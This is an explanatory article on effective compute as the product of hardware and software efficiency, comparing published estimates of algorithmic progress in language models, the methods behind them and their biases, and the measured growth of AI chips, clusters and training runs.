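# Separating software and hardware contributions to AI progress, and finding five-year periods of hardware-driven growth

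## What effective compute is and which quantities multiply to give it

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, adjusted for how well the system's software uses that computation. It is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out multiplied by the efficiency of the software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn those operations into ability. Researchers use effective compute to compare systems from different years on one scale, and to ask how much of AI's progress came from hardware and how much from software.

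The split matters because the two factors grow in different ways. More physical computation takes chips, buildings, electricity and money. A better training method works on every chip already in place, but a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, includes this asymmetry in its equations.

### Training, capability and scaling laws

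Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have trillions of parameters. Training consists of repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters so that the outputs fit the examples better. This requires additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Using the trained system, for example to answer questions or label pictures, is called inference.

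Capability means performance on a chosen measure, such as the share of photographs a system labels correctly, its score on an exam-like benchmark, or its "loss", which is its error in predicting text it has not seen before.

Loss falls with training compute along smooth curves, and the formulas for these curves go by the name of scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a well-known one for language models in 2022, and Epoch AI used it in a 2023 model for forecasting advanced AI:

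L = L₀ + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Compute rises with the product of N and D, so doubling both roughly quadruples it, while the other two terms shrink by about 21 and 18 percent. Researchers can use compute as a yardstick only because these returns, though slow, are dependable. Similar laws hold in protein structure prediction, acoustic modelling and recommendation systems, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

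### The identity E = A × C

Let C stand for physical compute, A for software efficiency and E for effective compute. Then

E = A × C

The unit of A is effective FLOP per actual FLOP, and it needs a base year in which A equals 1.

Suppose that in the base year a laboratory needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that scores 70 percent on some test. Two years later, a better method reaches 70 percent with 10^24 FLOP, so software efficiency has risen from 1 to 3. If the laboratory runs the new method with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 3 × (3 × 10^24) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model should then score as well as one trained by the old method with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of physical compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates describes this efficiency gain as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against compute.

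This factor of three is called a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain generally as f(C), where the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Because f is a function of C, the gain can change with the size of the run. The plain identity uses one number for A, so it assumes the gain is the same at every size.

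### The factors of physical compute

Physical compute is itself a product:

C = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s according to *GATE*. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the total.

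Economists and forecasters often express the same quantity as money spent multiplied by FLOP per dollar. One H100 costs roughly $30,000 and delivers about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year. Large installations get fewer FLOP per dollar because they also need cooling, power supply, fast networks and specialised staff. This breakdown distinguishes two kinds of hardware growth, better chips and bigger budgets, that a FLOP count alone combines.

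Developers often do not publish these figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, covers two ways of estimating training compute without a disclosed FLOP total. The hardware-based method estimates it from the chips used and how long they ran, and the parameter-based method estimates it from the size of the model.

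Some software improvements count towards C rather than A. A programmer who writes better low-level code for a chip raises utilisation, which increases C without any new hardware. Lower-precision arithmetic also increases C because it lets a chip do more operations per second, though it rounds each number more coarsely.

### Why analysts work in logarithms

A product is awkward to divide into shares. If physical compute quadruples in a year while software efficiency triples, effective compute rises twelvefold, and there is no natural sense in which 4 and 3 are "parts" of 12. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

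log E = log A + log C

In base-10 logarithms, the year's growth is then 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) from software plus 0.60 from physical compute, for a total of 1.08. The hardware share is the fraction of this growth that came from physical compute, which is 0.60 of 1.08, or 56 percent.

Papers give growth rates as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude a year, or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 / log₁₀ g months.

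| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months | 5.7× |
| 1.68× | 0.23 | 16 months | 13× |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 32× |
| 2.51× | 0.40 | 9 months | 100× |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

Small differences in the annual growth factor become large over five years. Growth rates add when they are measured in orders of magnitude per year, but doubling times do not. In the example, physical compute doubles every 6 months and software efficiency every 7.6 months, so effective compute doubles every 3.3 months.

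### From AlexNet to forecasting models

Hernandez and Brown, both at the AI company OpenAI, gave the idea its modern form in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. This was 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's first five guesses. They trained later network designs, mostly from public code, until they matched AlexNet. They calculated the total operations used to train each one by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the data and by the number of passes.

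EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it used 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, taken as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain.

The 44-fold gain is a rough estimate because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of parameter updates, often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient. Gains also varied by task and accuracy target, with a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation and a tenfold gain in about four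 years for a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in physical compute by the growth in software efficiency. The physical compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and software efficiency on the AlexNet task had grown 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They asked the reader to imagine scaling up the 2012 models to 2018 performance with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

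The two comparisons give opposite results. In the first, software improved 44-fold and hardware 11-fold, so software contributed more. In the second, software improved 25-fold while physical compute grew 300,000-fold, so physical compute accounts for four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The results differ because the second comparison includes increased spending. At the pace of Moore's law, chips improved about eightfold in those six years, and the remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from spending more and running more chips in parallel. A claim that "hardware" or "software" drove AI progress therefore needs to specify whether hardware includes the budget.

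OpenAI's summary of the work compared compute to money under inflation, because a FLOP in 2012 and a FLOP in 2019 did not achieve the same thing. Forecasters then adopted this way of adjusting compute. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) wrote the effective compute of the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars, and added the three growth rates to get its overall growth rate. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected human investment alone to add roughly half an order of magnitude a year, which would close that gap in about eight years. His fuller simulation, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave a median of about three years. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, transformative AI arrives in the first year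 in which the same product exceeds an estimated requirement.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended the measurement to text by fitting a scaling law in which each parameter and each unit of data counts for more over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used compute and algorithms to project the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In that model, algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the growth of both A and C, even though the identity treats them as separate factors. The identity can be used to measure how much each factor grew, but not to explain why.

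### Software efficiency as a residual

Nobody can read A off an instrument. Hernandez and Brown came close, because they retrained old and new networks and counted operations. That is rarely affordable for the largest systems. The usual course is to observe what a model can do, work out how much compute base-year software would have needed to do it, and divide by the compute that the developer used:

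A = E / C, or log A = log E − log C

Economists use the same procedure when they measure a country's output, labour and capital, and call the output growth that labour and capital do not explain total factor productivity. It represents technology and better organisation, but it also includes any errors in the other figures. Studies of game-playing programs did something similar before the term effective compute was common. In a 2013 review that Hernandez and Brown describe, Katja Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware improved chess and Go programs, and attributed all the improvement that Moore's law did not explain to software.

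So if C is underestimated by some factor, A is overestimated by the same factor, and vice versa. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and outsiders estimate 10^25, software efficiency looks twice as high as it was. A constant proportional error doesn't affect growth rates, because it cancels between the first year and the last. But if the error changes over time, even a modest one can outweigh the real growth over a short period. The newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The essay sets such figures aside as dubious.

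Errors in measuring capability distort the estimate in the same way. When developers tune a model to a benchmark, its score rises by more than its general ability, and the excess is counted as software progress. Even without tuning, the result depends on the measure chosen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says that effective compute is always relative to a particular measure of performance, so a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 when judged by loss and a different multiple when judged by an exam. The paper suggests that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but it advises regulators not to rely on effective compute for now.

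### Where the concept strains

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. That is a software gain of more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but including the teacher's training brings the total to 103 percent of BERT's compute, which eliminates the gain. Whether to include the teacher depends on the question being asked. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does much less to extend what the best models can do, and a single value of A cannot distinguish these two effects.

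Computation at inference is a different sort of trouble. A model can often do better if it works longer on each problem, for instance by writing out intermediate steps or by generating many answers and picking the best. None of this work appears in C as long as C counts only training. The improvement therefore goes to A, even when what paid for it was more chips. *GATE* deals with this through a multiplier:

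combined compute = training compute × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the factor by which inference compute rises, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one of training compute. Available evidence puts m between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model that took 10^30 FLOP to train and uses 100 times more inference compute on each hard problem is equivalent to a model that took 10^31 FLOP to train. Most single techniques can shift no more than one or two orders of magnitude between training and inference, and the extra inference compute is needed every time the model is used, whereas training happens once.

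Equal values of C are also not always equally useful, because some training steps have to run in sequence. A thousand chips running for a day may achieve less than one chip running for a thousand days, although the FLOP count is the same.

A is hardest to measure for new abilities. The 44-fold gain starts from AlexNet and excludes AlexNet's own contribution, because no earlier system had performed at that level. Hernandez and Brown guessed that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, could have needed at least a thousand times more compute to reach the level of AlphaGo, the later Go program, by scaling alone. Measured from brute-force search, the factor is astronomical. If no amount of compute would have given the older software the ability, A has no finite value.

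Davidson excludes that possibility by assuming that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. This assumption is reasonable for a refinement of an existing method, but much less so for a new kind of method. After a new kind of method arrives, effective compute can grow enormously when measured in units of the old method but only slightly in units of the new one, so hardware's share of the growth depends on which units are used. Hernandez and Brown recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute for both the old and new methods in such cases, instead of a single ratio.

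## Estimating how fast software improves

Retraining old and new networks, as Hernandez and Brown did, is too expensive for the largest language models, so researchers estimate software progress in those models from records of existing training runs. Each record must include the run's physical compute, the finished model's capability and its release date. For language models, the resulting estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 243 and nearly 800 million.

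### Fixing a capability level

One method measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The researcher picks a narrow band of capability, since few models have exactly the same score, and finds the first model in the band with a usable compute estimate. The researcher then adds each later model that reached the band with less compute than any earlier model in it. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against date gives the rate. For example, if the lowest compute in the band was 10^24 FLOP in January 2023 and 10^23 FLOP in January 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

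Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. His results in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" progress is the reduction in the training compute that later developers need to match a level somebody has already reached. Epoch AI gives his median as 16-fold and his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

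The line is often fitted to only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope. If the first model used unusually large amounts of compute for its capability, the line starts high and later progress looks rapid. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, xAI's Grok models were suspected of having this effect. Scher replied that several capability levels without the suspect models still gave slopes of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold to 26-fold. The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. Scher gave more weight to higher levels, partly because people have stopped building and testing very weak models, which leaves little recent data at low levels.

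Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found the same sensitivity earlier in image recognition, where moving from an easy threshold to a hard one can change the estimated pace about tenfold. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent ones, so using a hard threshold means attributing nearly all the improvement to software.

A related comparison holds compute constant and measures the gain in capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into a difference in compute, using the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models. This gives an estimated software improvement of twofold to fivefold a year, based on one pair of models and one exam.

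### Fitting a scaling law that includes the date

The alternative is to put every model into one equation that links capability, compute and date, and to let a fitting procedure find the rate. The estimate that later work usually starts from is in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

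L = L₀ + p / N_eff^α + q / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, while t is the number of years since a reference date. The fit determines the constants p, q, α and β and the growth rates g_N and g_D. L₀, the loss that no amount of training removes, was so hard to estimate that the preferred version leaves it out, which barely changed the results. Physical compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better software multiplies effective compute by e^(g_N + g_D) each year. For example, if the two rates add up to 0.99, software efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year and doubles every 8.4 months.

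Ho and his co-authors collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and found all the inputs to the equation for 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the team measured capability by how well each model predicts text in three standard collections. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its performance from the rest.

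The preferred version gave the doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and most later writers round it to three. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a good part of the total. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

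The main difficulty is that developers scaled up their models and improved their methods at the same time, so a fit that attributes more of the improvement to one and less to the other can match the data almost as well. The extrapolation also goes beyond the observations. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction.

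### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Low error in predicting text is a poor guide to whether a model can fix software or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks for those skills exist, but most wear out within a year or two because new models reach the top of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. For a given model and benchmark they assume

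score = σ(α × (S − d))

where S is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, a much weaker one scores near zero, and a much stronger one scores near 100.

The team fitted all the values of S, d and α at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. This is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If some models have scores on both an old test and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new test is. Since one could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any predicted score, the team fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.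 The best models available improved by 0.55 units a year.

Compute enters only in the next step, where the capability of each model becomes

S = k × ln C + b

C is physical training compute. The slope k is the return to compute, and the intercept b is the quality of the software. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. To stay at the same S, the term k × ln C must fall by Δb, so ln C falls by Δb / k and the compute requirement shrinks by a factor of

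e^(Δb / k)

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. They then subtracted k × ln C from each model's capability to get b. Among models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual factor is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

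This number depends heavily on k. If k is smaller, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so more of it is attributed to b, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. As a rough example, if compute grows fourfold in a year and frontier capability grows by 0.55 units, software efficiency must grow by a factor of e^(0.55 / k) / 4.

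| Where k comes from | k | Annual software gain by this arithmetic | Gain that Ho and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 24× | 20× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6.6× | 6× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 3.9× | 4× |
| All models with compute data | 0.22 | 3.0× | 2.7× |

Almost all the difference between a threefold and a twentyfold rate comes from the return to compute, and the main estimate of that return is based on twelve models. Ho and colleagues are wary of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their range across the three families is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

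The slope in the last row is probably too high, because it comes from comparing models released at different dates. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope of a line through all of them includes the effects of both. Adding the release date to the regression is meant to correct this, and it raises the estimate to twentyfold a year, with a confidence interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. But compute and date rise together so closely that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

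The team also tried the fixed-capability method on the new scale, using bands 0.3 units wide with at least three record-setting models in each. The ten bands that qualified gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The team trusts these estimates less than the sixfold one and uses them as a check.

### An estimate from the length of tasks

In an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the rate of software progress using a different unit of capability, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

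The calculation has the same structure as before. If the time horizon depends on effective compute with elasticity γ, so that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens it by γ percent, then

software growth = (time-horizon growth / γ) − physical-compute growth

with all three growth rates in natural logarithms. The authors estimated γ at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Doubling the compute thus lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent. METR's horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by γ gives 2.6 for effective compute. Physical compute growing fourfold a year accounts for 1.4 of this, which leaves about 1.2 for software, or a bit over threefold. With their own data the three authors get 3.5-fold, and a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

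Unlike the 2024 figure, this one includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems. Its slope still relies on two model families. One of them is Llama 3.1, for which Ho, Denain and colleagues got their strangest result.

### How the estimates compare

Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess, counting all training compute, was that software improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

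| Source | Models and measure | Annual gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, text prediction | about 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from families | many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | many benchmarks | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression with date | many benchmarks | 20× | 7× to 40× |
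| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | length of software tasks | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | all of the above | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Physical compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which falls inside nearly all of these intervals, so the estimates don't show whether software or hardware grew faster. A central value of threefold suggests that hardware did, while a central value of tenfold suggests that software did. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) list the estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold and use 3-fold in their own calculations.

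Other estimates are also near threefold a year, but they add less support than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with two of them. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The other is a threefold rate calculated from falling prices, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This rate measures a different quantity from the one in the table, because a price can drop when a model becomes cheaper to run, even if it took just as much compute to train.

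### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement may be a real change over time. The threefold estimate covers years up to 2023, and Scher's data start there. Ho and colleagues looked for a bend in the capability trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If k stays at 0.168 and compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the formula above gives software growth of about 2-fold a year before the bend and 15-fold after it. METR's time horizons changed similarly, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every four, which by the same arithmetic raises the implied rate of software growth from about 3-fold to 24-fold a year.

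A true rise of that size would reconcile much of the disagreement among the estimates in the table, but the evidence for it is mixed. In tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the detection method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. The apparent acceleration also began shortly before the release of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so some of the jump comes from extra inference compute that the formula counts as software progress.

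Compute figures for the newest models are also poor. Cunningham and colleagues describe the data since 2024, when the highest rates appear, as scarce and uncertain. Researchers can either guess the missing numbers or drop the models. Scher's analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates. He expects this to make his rate too low, if anything, but nobody can check until developers publish the figures.

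Post-training widens the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* excludes it by design, while the later estimates include some of its benefits, often without counting all the compute it uses. Epoch AI lists compute savings of 5-fold to 30-fold for single post-training techniques, and roughly 10-fold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Too little data on post-training compute is public to work out how fast these savings grow each year.

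Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks. Commenters on Scher's post thought this made his figures too high, since later models have had more such training and more exposure to leaked test questions. To estimate this effect, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which major developers publish their scores with ten on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is reassuring, but the comparison is a weak test because a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score, and skills that no benchmark covers are missing from both groups.

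Distillation can make catching up appear to take very little compute. It seems to matter less to the sixfold estimate, which fell only to fivefold when the team added back the models known to be distilled. However, the team could identify distilled models only from what developers had disclosed, and thought OpenAI might have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected to Scher's method but agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. But a high catch-up rate does not imply equally fast progress at the frontier, because a follower can copy methods and train on outputs that were not available to the leader.

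### When laboratories differ in software quality

The estimated rate may be wrong even if every compute figure is correct, because the 2024 scaling law gives all models from the same date the same software efficiency. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and a laboratory's choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good its software is. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate.

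Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year, and one of them uses ten times more compute. With k at 0.168, the extra compute should add 0.39 units of capability. But that laboratory also has better data, which adds another 0.2. Someone who assumes equal software will attribute the whole 0.59-unit gap to compute and estimate k at about 0.25. In the arithmetic used earlier, this lowers estimated software growth from 6.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year.

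The error can go the other way. If the smaller laboratory is short of chips and has developed better methods, worth 0.1 units, the visible gap is only 0.29, the estimate of k falls to about 0.125, and software growth appears to be 21-fold. The direction of the bias depends on whether the laboratories with the largest budgets tend to have the best software. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe that directly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

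Ho called the objection potentially "devastating" for his own 2024 paper. In his review for Epoch AI, he wrote that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates k within a single model family, which avoids comparing laboratories at that step but leaves very few models.

### Matching GPT-2

The training time needed to reach a fixed level of performance provides a narrow check that does not depend on a fitted return to compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to reach the pre-training loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a gain of about 2.5-fold per year, or a doubling time of just under nine months, which is close to the estimate from 2024.

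Code that keeps the chips busier shortens training time without reducing the FLOP, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute the whole fall in training time to algorithms. Faster chips did not contribute, because the runs all use equivalent hardware. The target is also tiny by current standards, and the figure hardly reflects post-training or methods that help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues present it as one simple way to measure progress and say that a fuller account would include later capabilities and the effects of scale.

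### Better data or better algorithms

An efficiency gain of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes inside the models. DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, almost six years after GPT-2, which implies a millionfold gain at that rate. Both models are transformers. As Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3's refinements do not look like a millionfold improvement.

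In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by other models and often aimed at the tasks the new model should do well. One of his examples is Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained on this kind of data. He also cites the data supplier Surge AI, which had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Companies would probably not pay so much if data quality made little difference.

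The statistical studies can neither confirm nor refute this. In the scaling law, D_eff rises whether the tokens are better or the algorithm gets more from each one, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists this ambiguity among its limitations. The 2024 fit attributed most of the gain to data efficiency rather than parameter efficiency, which is consistent with Millidge's view. Ho considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

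Ho accepts that data explains much of the progress but doubts it explains all of it. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Another possible explanation is that some innovations help more as training runs grow, so larger runs make old ideas look like new progress. But capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms are starting to contribute more than in the preceding few years, including working reinforcement learning methods (training by trial and reward) and larger changes to model design.

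Whether a gain came from data or algorithms does not affect A, but it does matter for separating software from hardware. Hiring human experts to write and check training examples costs money but uses very few FLOP. Synthetic data comes from running another model, and the usual compute figure excludes the compute used to run it, just as it excludes the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. If a laboratory uses thousands of chips to generate training text, the resulting gains will therefore look like software progress.

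## Measuring the growth of chips, datacentres and training runs

Published growth rates for AI hardware range from twofold to fivefold a year, which over five years compounds to a factor of 32 at the low end and 3,125 at the high end. Most of the difference comes from measuring different things. Physical compute still looks easier to measure than software efficiency, because companies buy chips, buildings and electricity and record them in their accounts.

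| Series | What it measures | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | FLOP performed to train one model | about 5× | since 2020 |
| Installed capacity | Rated speed of all the world's AI chips | about 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Leading clusters, speed | Rated speed of the largest groups of linked chips | about 2.5× | 2019–2025 |
| Leading clusters, power | Electricity those groups need | about 2× | 2019–2025 |

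E = A × C uses the growth of the largest training runs, where the size of a run is the number of operations that went into one model. Installed capacity is the computing power available worldwide for training and using AI. The size of the leading clusters limits how large a run a company can carry out in one place. Capacity and cluster performance are measured in operations per second, so a longer run uses more training compute on the same machines.

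### Training runs

Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 90 percent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years. The largest known run, Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many of the totals are estimated by outsiders, so the figure for a single model can be much less certain than the trend.

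A laboratory's next flagship model is also not always its largest. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Its very large predecessor, GPT-4.5, had disappointed many people, and Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that he thought OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

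### The world's stock of AI chips

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates them from chip makers' financial reports and other disclosures. In outline, it divides the revenue from each type of chip by the chip's price to get the number sold, then multiplies that number by the chip's rated speed to get computing capacity. Because chips differ, it gives the totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Capacity can grow faster than the number of chips. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of hardware data, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the capacity it shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

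By this method, installed capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch AI's analysis, gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports the same growth rate and a total capacity of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. But the index cites Epoch AI's research, so its growth rate is probably not an independent check.

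The total also depends on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start operating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. However, NVIDIA may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, well before they reach a datacentre. A constant delay barely changes the growth rate, but if the delay shortens, operating capacity grows faster than sales.

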